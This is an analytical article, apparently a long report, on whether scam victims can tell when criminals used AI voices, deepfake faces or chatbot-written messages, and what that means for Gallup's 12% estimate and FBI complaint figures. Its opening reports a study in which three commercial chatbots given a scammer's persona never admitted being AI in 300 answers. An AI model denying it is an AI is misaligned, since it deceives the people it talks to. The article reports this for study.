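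Asking scammers whether they are AI doesn't help either. The researchers gave three commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the persona from the experiment, then asked each model five versions of "Are you an AI?", 20 times per version. They got no admission in any of the 300 answers. Those models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

### Voices and faces on calls

Victims directly hear cloned voices and see false faces, which most people would call deepfakes. Gressel and colleagues class synthetic media as routine in romance-baiting, meaning that at least three-quarters of the 34 insiders reported it. Their main example is a short video call in which software replaces the worker's face with the invented lover's to reassure a victim who has begun to doubt. Such calls rarely happen during a scam, and some compounds have a real person play the lover instead.

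Voice cloning is cheap, with one service offering it for as little as $5 a month (Barrington, Cooper and Farid, 2024, *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*). Most phone scams don't need a clone, though. When a scammer poses as a tech support worker or a bank employee, the victim has probably never heard the real person speak, so any plausible voice will do, whether it is a criminal's own or comes from an off-the-shelf speech program. The victim must then judge from the sound alone whether a human is speaking.

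### How well listeners recognise AI voices

Two numbers measure how well people detect fake recordings. The hit rate is the share of fake recordings they call fake, and the false-alarm rate is the share of genuine recordings they call fake. The hit rate means little without the false-alarm rate, since anyone can reach a 100% hit rate by calling every recording fake.

Barrington and colleagues played clips to 300 people recruited online and asked whether each voice was real or AI-generated. Half the clips were real recordings of 220 speakers, and half were AI clones of the same speakers. Listeners correctly identified 60.8% of the clones but mistook 32.6% of the real voices for AI. They had heard two labelled examples of each kind beforehand. Most clips lasted only a few seconds, and listeners did better with longer ones.

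In a second test, 304 other people heard pairs of clips and said whether the same person was speaking in both, without being told that some voices might be AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, they said it was the same person about 80% of the time. They made that mistake a median of 11% of the time with two different people who had similar voices. This test is closer to a scam, where the victim is wondering who is calling rather than whether the voice is AI.

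The largest experiment, reported in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), was an online game in which 1,768 volunteers made 35,532 judgments about real recordings and voices from 138 AI systems. Players called the AI voices fake 71.2% of the time, but they also called the real recordings fake 35.9% of the time. For voices from commercial services, which scammers can easily buy, the detection rate fell to 61.3%, only about 1.7 times the rate at which players called real recordings fake.

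The 2021 version of the game had nearly the same hit rate, 72.9%, but a lower false-alarm rate, 27.3%. Müller and Choong interpret the change as growing distrust of genuine speech. They may be right, but some of the real audio in the 2026 game came from collections that did not exist in 2021, and those recordings may have been harder to judge. The fakes came from 13 older systems in 2021 and 138 mostly newer ones in 2026, so the similar hit rates don't show that AI voices have stopped improving.

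The experiment most like a scam call was also the smallest, with 22 American participants. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026), two human speakers and two AI voices read the openings of four scam calls, such as a warning about bank fraud and news of a lottery win. Each voice read its scripts once calmly and once urgently. Participants labelled the 16 clips as human, AI or "unsure", and were right 37.5% of the time.

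The researchers call this worse than chance, but they counted every "unsure" as a wrong answer. Someone who chose "unsure" for a fifth of the clips and guessed the rest would score only 40% on average. A better measure is how often participants said "AI" for each kind of voice, and they were about as likely to say it for a human voice as for an AI one. The published results for each clip imply that they said "AI" between 27% and 44% of the time for AI voices and between 40% and 49% of the time for human voices.

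Participants were confident in many of their wrong answers. They took pauses and an "um" as proof of a human, although the researchers had written these into the scripts for both kinds of voice. They also labelled some human speakers as AI for sounding flat or too crisp. A few relied on the situation instead of the sound, reasoning that banks often use automated systems. Survey respondents could easily reason the same way and report a recorded robocall as AI.

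Listeners mostly did somewhat better in older experiments. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in English and Mandarin in which listeners spotted about 73% of fakes, and hearing examples first barely helped. Gohsen, Libera and colleagues (2026), in *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?*, reviewed 12 earlier studies, many of which reported accuracy between 60% and 80%. In one exception, people recognised a clone only 37% of the time, even though they knew the professor whose voice it copied.

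### Faces, video and text

Barrington and colleagues cite older studies in which people did no better than chance at telling AI-generated portraits from real photographs. Older results for video range from slightly above chance for clips of people talking to at least 80% accuracy for political speeches, where the speaker is usually famous. A 2024 review of 56 studies, cited by Müller and Choong, found an average accuracy of 55.5% across all types of media.

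Participants did better in a newer video experiment, *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026). Each clip showed a named person, and participants judged whether the clip was authentic. They correctly identified 73.3% of the manipulated clips, and in one category they wrongly rejected only 9.6% of the genuine ones. Even so, just 37.5% of participants believed they could detect deepfakes in daily life.

| Study | What people judged | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
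|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington and colleagues | Whether a short voice clip was real or cloned | 60.8% | 32.6% |
| Müller and Choong | Whether a voice clip was real or fake | 71.2% | 35.9% |
| Müller and Choong, commercial voices only | The same | 61.3% | 35.9% |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Whether a human or an AI was reading a scam script | 27% to 44% | 40% to 49% |
| *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* | Whether a video of a named person was authentic | 73.3% | 9.6% in one category |
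| Gressel and colleagues | Which of two chat partners had been an AI | 91% | 9% |

Experiments on phishing, in which criminals send deceptive messages to steal passwords or money, usually test whether people can recognise a trick rather than whether they can recognise AI writing. An employee could correctly reject a fake invoice without knowing whether a person or AI wrote it. In *Nebulon Enterprise Simulated Threats for Phishing Research (NEST-Phish)* (2026), for example, 30 people sorted 146 emails each into phishing and legitimate. They caught 74.7% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged 11.2% of the legitimate ones.

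*Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026) tested phishing emails that an AI wrote using people's public social media posts. The researchers did not tell participants that the study was about AI. Participants rated real phishing emails 1.61 points more suspicious than harmless ones on average, but rated the AI-written emails 0.36 points less suspicious than harmless ones. The personal details may have mattered as much as the quality of the writing. Either way, a reader who finds a phishing email less suspicious than a harmless one is unlikely to wonder whether a chatbot wrote it.

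### Why victims may do better or worse than participants

Participants usually knew that some clips were fake and listened for signs of it, while a victim on the phone had no such warning and was thinking about the supposed emergency or the bank account. Telephone lines also carry a narrower range of frequencies than a good recording, which can hide flaws in a synthetic voice. Players in the game by Müller and Choong could replay a clip as often as they liked and learned the right answer after each one. Their accuracy rose from 67% in the first five rounds to 71% after the fifteenth. Victims can rarely replay a call, and many never find out how the scammer made the voice.

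The effect of pressure is less clear. Gohsen and colleagues asked 30 people to judge cloned newsreaders' voices while doing a simple memory task, which did not generally make their judgments worse. Participants did better when they watched related news footage instead. But keeping track of the previous item in a sequence is very different from believing that a grandson is in jail, so the experiment shows only that mild distraction does little harm.

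Victims also had some advantages. A scam call can last many minutes and a romance scam many months, which gives the victim far more to go on than a five-second clip. By the time they answered Gallup's questions, they also knew the other person had been lying. Those who still had the messages could reread them, and those who had sent money to a "relative" could ask the real one. But someone scammed in January 2025 had to judge a voice they had last heard about a year earlier.

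Many victims had also reported the scam to a bank or the police, who could sometimes tell them what had happened. Gallup recounts that the woman who paid for her cat's surgery learned she had been scammed after her husband called the city police. But the police did not tell him whether the voice on the phone was real. A bank would seldom know that either, because it normally sees the payment but not the conversation.

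Hindsight can also lead victims to suspect AI when scammers didn't use it. The same woman said the scammers "had the perfect answer" to every question she asked. A chatbot could have produced those answers, but so could a good script or a criminal who had made the same call many times. Someone who has read about AI scams might well assume it was a chatbot.

The laboratory rates are a poor guide to how often victims in Gallup's survey missed AI or reported it by mistake. People who expect half the clips to be fake will say "fake" often, so they catch more fakes but also mislabel more real clips. A victim who never thought about AI would miss nearly every case of it but would also rarely report it by mistake. Any correction of the 12% therefore depends heavily on assumptions.

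### Which uses a victim could name in a survey

Victims are most likely to recognize AI when scammers use it to imitate someone they know. If a caller sounded exactly like a grandson, and the grandson says he never called, AI is a reasonable explanation. It is still an inference, because criminals posed as grandchildren long before voice cloning, and a frightened grandparent may remember the voice as more convincing than it was. Victims may also learn that a video of a celebrity recommending an investment was fake, because the celebrity publicly denies it or the news reports it.

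Other uses leave traces that some victims would notice. A swapped face may flicker when the person turns their head, a chatbot may reply to a long message within a second, or a product photo may show a jacket with three sleeves. Victims would notice only the careless cases, so their answers would depend on how well the scammer used AI as well as on whether they used it.

Almost no victim could notice the uses of AI that the scam workers and AI developers describe most often. A message that AI translated or polished, or that a worker copied from ChatGPT, looks the same as one that a fluent criminal wrote unaided. Victims are even less likely to notice AI that helped choose them as targets, draft a sales script or keep the compound's accounts. A respondent could therefore truthfully report seeing no sign of AI in a scam where a chatbot helped write every message.

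## How far the true AI share could be from 12 percent

Respondents who fail to recognize that a scam used AI lower Gallup's 12% figure, and those who report AI by mistake raise it. These errors partly cancel out, so evidence that victims often miss AI does not by itself show that 12% is an undercount.

Two rates describe how often respondents are right. Sensitivity is the share of scams with AI in which the respondent says yes, the equivalent of the hit rate in an experiment. Specificity is the share of scams without AI in which the respondent says no, or 100% minus the false-alarm rate. Together with the true share, they determine what a survey finds:

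observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

The first product is the share of scams correctly reported as involving AI, and the second is the share wrongly reported as involving it. For example, if 20% of scams used AI, and respondents recognised half of those but also reported AI in 5% of the others, the measured share would be 10% + 4% = 14%.

### Correcting the 12 percent

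Epidemiologists face the same problem when they use an imperfect test to estimate how common a disease is. Their usual solution is to rearrange the formula:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This is the Rogan–Gladen estimator, published in 1978. The numerator is the observed share minus the false-alarm rate. The denominator is the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, which measures how much more often people say yes when AI was involved than when it wasn't. If that difference is zero, a yes carries no information and the formula fails.

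Even a low false-positive rate can greatly inflate an estimate. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues apply the formula to a rapid HIV test taken by 225 pregnant people in East Africa in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Twelve tested positive, or 5.3%. The test detects 94.1% of infections and gives the right result for 96.9% of uninfected people, but the corrected figure is only 2.4%, because false positives would account for more than half of the twelve.

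Nobody has measured either rate for Gallup's AI question, so the table shows what 12% would mean under four assumptions.

| Sensitivity | Specificity | True AI share | AI scams missed, per 1,000 scams | False alarms, per 1,000 scams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 98% | 36% | 250 | 13 |
| 50% | 95% | 16% | 78 | 42 |
| 80% | 95% | 9% | 19 | 45 |
| 60% | 88% | 0% | 0 | 120 |

In the last row, respondents say AI was involved in 12% of the scams that didn't use it, which would produce Gallup's result even if no scammer used AI.

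The correction also magnifies sampling error, because it divides the 3.4-point margin on the 12% by the same denominator. Even if both rates were known exactly, the true share could be anywhere between 24% and 48% in the first row, or between 5% and 14% in the third.

Gallup's result rules out some combinations of false-alarm rate and sensitivity. The observed share always lies between the two, so if respondents did better than chance, their false-alarm rate was at most 12%, or about 15% allowing for sampling error. Players in the listening game run by Müller and Choong called more than a third of real recordings fake. Putting their rates into the formula gives a true AI share of minus 68%, which is impossible. Edwards and colleagues explain that such a result can mean that one study's rates do not apply to another. That is likely here, since the players expected half the clips to be fake.

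### When 12 percent is an undercount

The 12% figure is too low only if missed AI scams outnumber scams wrongly attributed to AI. The Bristol Vaccine Centre gives the same condition for medical tests in the documentation for its statistics software. If a disease affects 10% of people and a test detects 80% of cases, the two errors cancel out when the test correctly clears 97.8% of people without the disease. If it clears a smaller share, the test makes the disease look more common than it is.

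If the true AI share were exactly 12%, scams without AI would outnumber scams with it by about seven to one. Wrongly reporting AI in 1% of the scams without it would therefore offset missing about 7% of the scams with it. If respondents miss half of the AI scams, the true share is above 12% as long as they wrongly report AI in fewer than 6.8% of the others. If they miss a fifth, that limit is 2.7%.

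Researchers argued over the same issue in the 1990s, when surveys suggested that Americans used guns in self-defence millions of times a year. The Harvard Injury Control Research Center's *Gun Threats and Self-Defense Gun Use* summarises David Hemenway's argument that false positives can greatly inflate estimates of rare events. Kleck and Gertz (1997), who had run one of the surveys, replied that the error depends on the balance between false positives and false negatives, and that Hemenway had made no effort to measure the false negatives. Their logic was right, but the rarer an event is, the more respondents have not experienced it and so can only make the mistake that raises the estimate. Some kinds of AI scam may be rare enough for this to matter.

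### Evidence that respondents missed AI

The best evidence for missed cases concerns text. In *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) ran AI-text detectors on hundreds of thousands of malicious emails caught by the security company Barracuda. They estimated that by April 2025, AI had generated at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise attempts. Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers mainly used AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors.

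In Gallup's survey, 45% of the scams involved email. If AI wrote the emails in half of those scams, they alone would bring the true share to about 23%. At the lower rate for business email compromise, they would contribute about 6%. Both rates may be wrong for these scams, because emails that filters catch can differ from emails that cost people money. The calculation also leaves out text messages, which were as common as email, along with direct messages, ads and websites.

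*Generative AI Models* (2024) lists other possible uses that would be hard to spot, such as copying an executive's writing style to get an employee to make a payment, or generating realistic logos for a phishing email. The list doesn't show how often criminals do these things. Gressel and colleagues' interviews with scam workers are better evidence of actual use.

### Evidence that respondents saw AI where there was none

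Victims described calls that sound like voice cloning long before criminals could clone voices. In January 2012, a man in his 70s from Bangor, Maine, wired about $7,000 to a caller who posed as his grandson and said he was in jail in Spain. The Bangor Daily News (2012) reported that the man told police the caller sounded exactly like his grandson. In the U.S. Postal Inspection Service's *Grandparent Scam PSA* (2019), a woman says of her caller, "Sounded exactly like him."

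Human callers still run such scams on a large scale. *Operators of Transnational Elder Fraud Scheme Plead Guilty* (U.S. Attorney's Office, District of Massachusetts, 2026) describes call centres in the Dominican Republic that took more than $5 million from over 400 people with an average age of 84. An employee called the "opener" pretended to be a grandchild who had been in an accident, and a "closer" then rang as the grandchild's lawyer. The press release doesn't mention AI.

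Someone who gets such a call today can attribute the familiar voice to voice cloning, an explanation the man in Bangor did not have. The FTC wrote in its 2023 alert that the caller "sounds just like him", asked how that could be a scam and answered, "Voice cloning, that's how." Such warnings came before there was much evidence about the use of voice cloning in scams. The host of an AARP podcast on voice cloning said that year that "all we have are scattered anecdotes". Two years later, the FTC still had no specific data on voice-cloning scams, according to Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025).

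Victims may also find it less painful to blame AI than to admit that an ordinary liar convinced them. No survey has tested this, but The Standard's *20 minutes of terror* reports that a woman who went public about a voice impersonation call heard from many other victims who stayed anonymous out of shame.

The question's format could add more false alarms. *When Online Survey Respondents Only Select Some That Apply* (Lau and Kennedy, 2019) reports an experiment with 4,581 US adults. Half ticked the bad experiences on a list that had happened to them or their family, and the other half answered yes or no to each one. All twelve experiences got more yeses than ticks, by an average of 8 percentage points. For example, 19% said yes to having been refused coverage by a health insurer, while 13% ticked it.

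Lau and Kennedy concluded that the yes-or-no answers were more accurate, because people have little reason to invent a bankruptcy or an addiction. That reasoning is weaker for AI, since it isn't embarrassing to say that a scammer used it. The format may also affect answers more when items are vague. In an earlier Pew experiment, 78% said yes when asked if "honor and duty are my core values" described them well, but only 44% ticked it in a list. "AI or a deepfake" is less vague than that statement but vaguer than a refusal by an insurer.

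Respondents who didn't know whether the scam involved AI could have pushed the 12% up or down. In *Deepfakes and scientific knowledge dissemination*, an experiment with videos about climate change, participants answered "Cannot Tell" in 10% to 20% of their responses. If 15% of Gallup's respondents were equally unsure, had no such option and guessed at random, half of them would have said yes, accounting for 7.5 of the 12 percentage points. But people who saw no sign of AI would more likely have said no than guessed.

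Experiments don't show a consistent tendency to call genuine media fake. In *Warning*, a 2023 study of speech deepfakes by Mai and colleagues, listeners called 32% of real recordings fake. People are often more trusting of video. Participants in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026) identified real videos more reliably than deepfakes, and the researchers link this to a "realness bias", a tendency to assume a video is authentic. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?*, participants called between 2% and 28% of genuine clips fake, depending on the category of video.

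Roughly four in ten answers were about someone else's scam, and these respondents may miss AI or wrongly report it more often than personal victims do. Suppose personal victims recognise AI in half the scams that involve it and wrongly report it in 5% of those that don't, as in the second row of the table. The true share would rise from 16% to 20% if the other respondents recognised AI only a quarter of the time, or fall to 12% if they instead wrongly reported it 10% of the time.

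### How the definition changes the answer

Sensitivity and specificity both depend on what counts as AI. A respondent who says yes because of a chatbot-written email is correct if any use of AI counts, but is a false positive if only cloned voices and faked faces count. The hypothetical figures below show how the same answers can undercount AI scams under one definition and overcount them under the other.

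| What the scammer used | Scams | Respondents who say yes |
|---|---|---|
| A cloned voice or false face | 40 | 24 |
| AI for text, images or other tasks only | 360 | 54 |
| No AI | 600 | 42 |
| Total | 1,000 | 120 |

In this example, the survey finds that 12% of scams involved AI. That is less than a third of the true share if any use of AI counts (40%), and three times the true share if only cloned voices and fake faces count (4%).

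Under the broad definition, 12% is very likely an undercount. Scammers commonly use AI for writing and translation, and victims can hardly ever tell. Gallup's result also limits the false-alarm rate, the share of non-AI scams that victims wrongly attribute to AI, to about 12%. If respondents recognise only a fifth of AI scams, the true share could be as low as 12% only if they also wrongly attributed 11% of non-AI scams to AI.

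If only cloned voices and false faces count, the 12% could be too high or too low. Victims are more likely to notice these, so there are fewer missed cases to offset the false alarms. If respondents recognise 60% of these cloned voices and faces, 12% is an overcount when the false-alarm rate exceeds 5.5%. False alarms would include yes answers prompted by a suspicious email or product photo, and those from people who had spoken to a convincing human impostor.

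### How to measure the two errors

Researchers could check a sample of Gallup's cases by asking respondents for voicemails, messages, screenshots and web addresses. Experts would then judge whether the scammer had used AI, without knowing what the respondent had answered. They would need to check some of the noes as well as the yeses, because missed cases are found only among the noes. If AI turned up in 60% of the yeses and 10% of the noes, the true share would be:

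0.12 × 60% + 0.88 × 10% = 16%

The experts would make mistakes too. The automatic detector that Müller and Choong tested was right 94.5% of the time overall, but about 84% of the time for some newer kinds of synthetic voice. If a detector wrongly flagged 5% of human voices, it would raise 48 false alarms in the invented example above, more than the 40 scams that had a cloned voice or false face. Many victims would also have no recording to check. Those who had kept one may differ from the rest, for example because their scam took place by text message.

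Seized material would provide firmer evidence. Scripts, chat logs and payments to AI services can show how a criminal group worked, and its records may identify the victims. If investigators established that people had made every call in the Dominican case, researchers could ask the victims Gallup's question, and any yes based on the voice would be a false alarm. With 400 answers and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the margin of error would be about 2 percentage points. Researchers could use a case involving cloned voices to measure sensitivity, the share of victims who correctly answer yes. They would need several kinds of cases, because people in their 80s who lost money in a grandparent scam may answer differently from 30-year-olds who bought from a fake shop.

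A cheaper way to test specificity would be to ask people who were scammed before 2015 whether AI or a deepfake was involved. Nearly every yes would be a false positive. Hao and colleagues took a similar approach when they calibrated their detectors on emails from before the launch of ChatGPT, which AI had almost certainly not written. The survey test might understate the current false-positive rate, though, since people may rule out AI just because their scam happened so long ago.

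## Other counts of AI in American scams

Published figures for AI in American scams range from about 2% to 40% or more; Gallup's is 12%. They differ partly because different people decided whether AI was involved. Some counts rely on what victims wrote in complaints, some on what people told pollsters, and a few on analysts who examined the scammers' messages.

### Complaints to the FBI that mention AI

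The 2025 report on complaints to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) was the first in the centre's nearly 25-year history with a section on AI, according to HSToday. The FBI counted 22,364 AI-related complaints (2.2% of all complaints), with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). It did not track AI in earlier years, so these figures can't show whether the use of AI is growing.

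IC3 gives each complaint one crime type, such as investment or extortion, and can add "descriptors" for the tools involved. The "AI Related" descriptor means that the information reported "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". IC3's analysts review complaints "as appropriate", but the definition doesn't require them to find evidence of AI. A complaint can count if it says the caller's voice must have been AI or describes losing money on a fake platform that promised AI-run trading, even if the scammers never used AI. A complaint that doesn't mention AI isn't counted, even if the scammers used it.

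The average loss was about $39,900 in AI-related complaints and $20,700 in all complaints. Much of the gap comes from investment scams, which cost far more than most other crimes and make up 19% of AI-related complaints but 7% of all complaints, so the gap doesn't show that AI makes a scam more costly. Without investment scams, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100. If they had made up 7% of AI-related complaints too, the average AI-related loss would have been about $24,000.

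The table gives the FBI's figures for seven crime types, with the shares calculated from its totals for each type.

| Crime type | AI-related complaints | Share of complaints of this type | AI-related losses | Share of losses of this type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | 4,356 | 6.0% | $632.0 million | 7.3% |
| Extortion | 1,764 | 2.0% | $2.9 million | 2.4% |
| Employment | 691 | 2.8% | $12.6 million | 3.5% |
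| Confidence or romance | 626 | 2.7% | $19.0 million | 2.0% |
| Tech or customer support | 574 | 1.2% | $19.5 million | 0.9% |
| Government impersonation | 260 | 0.8% | $7.1 million | 0.9% |
| Business email compromise | 135 | 0.5% | $30.3 million | 1.0% |
| All complaints | 22,364 | 2.2% | $893.3 million | 4.3% |

Investment scams account for 71% of the AI-related losses. The FBI says scammers use AI to hold thousands of different conversations at once, and to fake videos and voices of celebrities and chief executives. It puts losses from grandparent ("distress") scams, the usual example in warnings about voice cloning, at just over $5 million, or about 0.6% of the AI-related total. It isn't clear whether all of these scams involved AI.

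People aged 60 and over mentioned AI in 1.6% of their complaints, compared with 2.4% for everyone else, including people who gave no age. Scammers may use AI less often against older people, or older people may be less likely to suspect it. But the older victims who did mention AI lost an average of $112,000, and their losses make up 39% of the AI-related total.

The breakdown by type is incomplete. All the crime types, including those not in the table, total only 13,496 AI-related complaints and $799 million. The FBI doesn't explain why the other 8,868 complaints are missing, or why its main breakdown by crime type leaves out about a quarter of all IC3 complaints. It also gives two counts of complaints that involved both AI and cryptocurrency, one of 7,623 with losses of $659 million and another of 8,712 with losses of $742 million. By either count, most of the AI-related losses involved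 cryptocurrency.

Investment complaints that mention AI account for only $632 million of the more than $8 billion lost to investment scams. The FBI takes this as proof that many victims don't know AI was involved. That may well be right, but the two numbers don't prove it, because they would be the same if the other scammers had not used AI.

### Why complaints give 2.2% and Gallup 12%

The different mix of crimes in the IC3 data explains very little of the gap. Many IC3 complaints aren't about scams in Gallup's sense, including those about data breaches, harassment and phishing messages that cost the recipient nothing. Keeping only the crime types in which someone usually deceives an individual out of money leaves 286,136 complaints, of which 7,422 (2.6%) mention AI. These types are investment, romance, tech support, government impersonation, employment, undelivered goods or payments, advance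 fees, real estate, lotteries, charities and overpayment.

How the information was collected probably matters much more. Gallup asked every respondent who described a scam whether AI was involved, while IC3's count depends on whether the complaint mentions it. People who want their money back have good reason to report account numbers, dates and amounts, but less reason to speculate about how the scammer made a voice. If victims mentioned AI unprompted in only one in five of the cases where they would say yes if asked, Gallup's 12% would become 2.4%.

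In Lau and Kennedy's experiment, which showed a milder version of this effect, people ticked fewer items on a list than they said yes to when asked about each one separately. Mentioning AI unprompted takes more initiative than ticking a box.

The two groups of victims also differ. Gallup's respondents answered anonymously, and most of their scams were never reported to a federal agency. People who complain to IC3 have usually lost more, and they may have learned more about the scam before filing. It's hard to say whether these differences make them more or less likely to blame AI.

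The 2.2% figure can be an accurate share of complaints that mention AI, and 12% an accurate estimate of the share of victims who would say yes when asked whether AI was involved. Either could still differ from the share of scams in which criminals used AI. IC3's figure has no sampling error because it covers every complaint, but that doesn't make it a better measure of AI use.

### The Consumer Federation's $6.3 billion

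The Consumer Federation of America estimated the "true" cost of AI-related crime by applying its usual multiplier for unreported losses to the FBI's figure:

7.1 × $893 million = $6.3 billion

It used the same multiplier on IC3's losses from all crimes to get its total of $148.2 billion. The $6.3 billion is therefore 4.3% of that total, the same share as in the FBI's data.

The press release, the Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026), instead suggests that AI losses come on top of the total. It says that AI-enabled fraud "added another $6.3 billion", which would make a combined $154.5 billion. The FBI's figures rule this out, because its crime types alone account for $20.3 billion of the $20.9 billion in reported losses. The $893 million in AI-related losses can't fit in the remaining amount, which is less than $0.6 billion,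 so much of it must already be counted under investment scams and other crimes.

The press release also calls the category "AI-enabled fraud", although the FBI's descriptor requires only a mention of AI and covers harassment and threats of violence as well as fraud.

The $6.3 billion is hard to interpret even as part of the total. The multiplier is meant to account for victims who never complained, but it doesn't correct for those who complained and didn't notice the AI, or who blamed AI by mistake. At best, the result estimates how much money AI-related complaints would involve if every victim complained.

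The multiplier may also be too high for these losses, because people are more likely to report large losses than small ones. Most of the money comes from investment complaints, in which the average AI-related loss was about $145,000. Gallup found a 20% federal reporting rate for scams costing $2,000 or more. If victims reported that share of the money, the total would be about $4.5 billion.

### Surveys that count contact with scammers

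Far more people encounter scam attempts than lose money to them. In the AP-NORC poll, 92% of adults said they encountered scam attempts at least once a month, while 17% said they had ever lost money to a scammer. In Consumer Reports' 2026 survey, 91% had encountered a digital attack or scam attempt and 17% had lost money. Both surveys used randomly recruited panels, so they are good evidence of this gap.

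Consumer Reports did not include AI in its 2026 list of scam types. The closest item was a scammer pretending to be someone the respondent knew, for example by text, email or voicemail, and about a third of adults had encountered that. Some of those voicemails may have used a cloned voice, but an ordinary text from an impersonator would also count. The previous year's survey did list deepfake videos, and 3% of those who had encountered an attack or scam selected that option.

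CBS News headlined its article on the survey "9 in 10 Americans have encountered a cyber scam as AI fuels fraud ...". The nine in ten are people who had ever encountered any of the scam attempts listed in the survey, including a spam message from a stranger. In the article, the point that AI makes scams cheaper to run comes from experts who spoke to CBS News.

*AI financial scams have already reached 2 out of 5 US consumers* (2026), from the credit card issuer Credit One Bank, reports that 40% of consumers "have faced" such scams. Gallup's results imply that only about 1.2% of adults would say AI featured in their household's costliest scam of 2025. Both results can be true, because a person can face a scam by receiving a message and deleting it.

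People receive so many scam attempts that 40% could have faced an AI scam even if hardly any attempts seemed to involve AI. Suppose someone gets one suspected scam a day, as 58% of adults in the AP-NORC poll do, and that each has a 1 in 700 chance of striking them as AI. Over a year, the chance of at least one such attempt would be:

1 − (699 ÷ 700)³⁶⁵ = 41%

A person who ignores a scam attempt also has less evidence than a victim for judging whether it used AI. They may have seen only one odd advertisement or heard a few seconds of a voice before hanging up.

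Credit One also says that AI scams led more than 84% to change their financial behaviour. That is twice the share who had faced one, so the figure must either be a percentage of that smaller group or include people who had only heard about the scams. A bank has an interest in preventing fraud, but polls like this also bring it publicity, and large numbers attract more attention.

Another commercial survey shows how much the choice of unit and panel can matter, although its published figures are for scams in general. Iris Powered by Generali's *Iris 2026 ICC Survey Highlights Consumer Gap* (2026) describes a March 2026 poll of 1,015 "voluntary members of an online panel". Iris belongs to an insurance company and sells identity and cyber protection, so widespread fear of scams is good for its business. Security Today's *Americans Overconfident Despite Rising Cyber Risks* (2026) reports three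 of its results:

- 69% of adults said scammers had targeted them in the past year.
- One in four had fallen victim to a scam.
- 70% of the victims had lost money.

The last two results imply that about 17.5% of adults lost money in a single year, three times Gallup's 5.8%. The gap is too large to be due to chance. Iris may have counted more kinds of fraud than Gallup did, but members of volunteer panels also tend to falsely answer yes more often. A company that asked such a panel's members whether they had faced AI scams could get a high figure for that reason alone.

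### Analysts and scammers as witnesses

Analysts can examine the messages directly instead of relying on what recipients noticed. Hao and colleagues ran AI-text detectors on malicious emails and estimated that AI had generated at least 14% of business email compromise attempts by April 2025. The FBI's data for that year include 24,768 complaints about this crime, of which only 135 (0.5%) contain any mention of AI. At the 14% rate, about 3,470 of the complaints would have involved AI-written emails.

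The comparison isn't exact. Hao and colleagues studied emails that a filter had caught, while many of the emails behind FBI complaints got past that kind of filter. The emails that got through may have been less likely to come from a chatbot, for instance if a criminal had copied an earlier message from a supplier's hacked account. The detectors can also make mistakes. But the analysts' rate is about 25 times the complainants' rate, and only very large errors could close that gap.

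People who worked in the scams are another source. The FBI says that organised groups in Southeast Asia carry out most cryptocurrency investment fraud, which cost Americans $7.2 billion in 2025. Gressel and colleagues asked 34 scam-compound insiders about AI, and all of them said ChatGPT was part of their daily work, but only 6% of investment complaints to IC3 mention AI. The 34 were not a random sample, and a compound that uses ChatGPT every day may not use it on every victim. Still, their accounts and the email analysis are much better evidence for the FBI's view that victims miss some uses of AI than the FBI's own comparison of investment losses.

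Cryptocurrency payments could provide another kind of evidence. Most transfers leave a public record, so analysts can sometimes trace a victim's money to a scam group's wallet and see where it goes next. If the wallet then pays a seller of face-swapping software, the group has probably bought an AI tool, but the payment wouldn't show whether the group used it on a particular victim. A count of these payments would also miss groups that use free chatbots or pay by card. It would therefore measure how many groups buy certain products with cryptocurrency, which could be very different from the share of scams that involve AI.

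| Source | Unit counted | Who judged that AI was involved | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FBI | Complaints to IC3 in 2025 | Complainants, by mentioning AI | 2.2% of complaints and 4.3% of losses |
| Consumer Federation of America | Estimated losses, including unreported ones | The same complainants | $6.3 billion, or 4.3% of its total |
| Gallup | Scams in 2025 that cost a household money | Respondents, when asked | 12% |
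| Consumer Reports, 2025 survey | People who had encountered a digital scam or attack | Respondents, from a list | 3% for deepfake video |
| Credit One Bank | Consumers | Respondents | 40% had "faced" AI financial scams |
| Hao and colleagues | Malicious emails caught by a security company | Analysts, using AI-text detectors | At least 51% of spam and 14% of business email compromise by April 2025 |
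| Gressel and colleagues | People who had worked in or around romance-baiting operations | The workers themselves | All 34 said ChatGPT was part of daily work |

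## How the figures were repeated and used

Gallup did little to publicise its AI result. The key findings, the press release and Malek Ash's article gave no AI figure, so journalists who worked from them had none to report. CPA Practice Advisor's *Americans Lost $68 Billion to Scams in 2025* (2026) reprints the press release from 23 July, with the words "released today" still in it three weeks after publication. AP, which had the results first, led with the large number of scam attempts and how few victims report them.

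Other outlets put AI in the headline. Benzinga used the phrase "As AI Fraud Explodes", and a story by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, which the Philippine Times republished, described AI and deepfakes as "driving" a $68 billion epidemic. The only AI result in Gallup's report, based on about 57 respondents who said yes, supports neither headline. Gallup published no figure for an earlier year to show that AI fraud is growing, and no figure for losses in AI scams to show that they drove the total.

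RT's article was more accurate than its headline and correctly described the 12% as a share of victims' scams. But Gallup would not have counted the article's main example of AI fraud, in which an employee of the engineering firm Arup sent criminals more than $25 million after a video call with deepfaked colleagues. That happened in January 2024, outside the year the survey covered, and the money belonged to a company rather than a household.

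In 2025, the Stop Scams Alliance itself warned on its website that AI was "about to make things much worse". The press release it issued with Gallup a year later did not mention AI.

### Errors in the coverage

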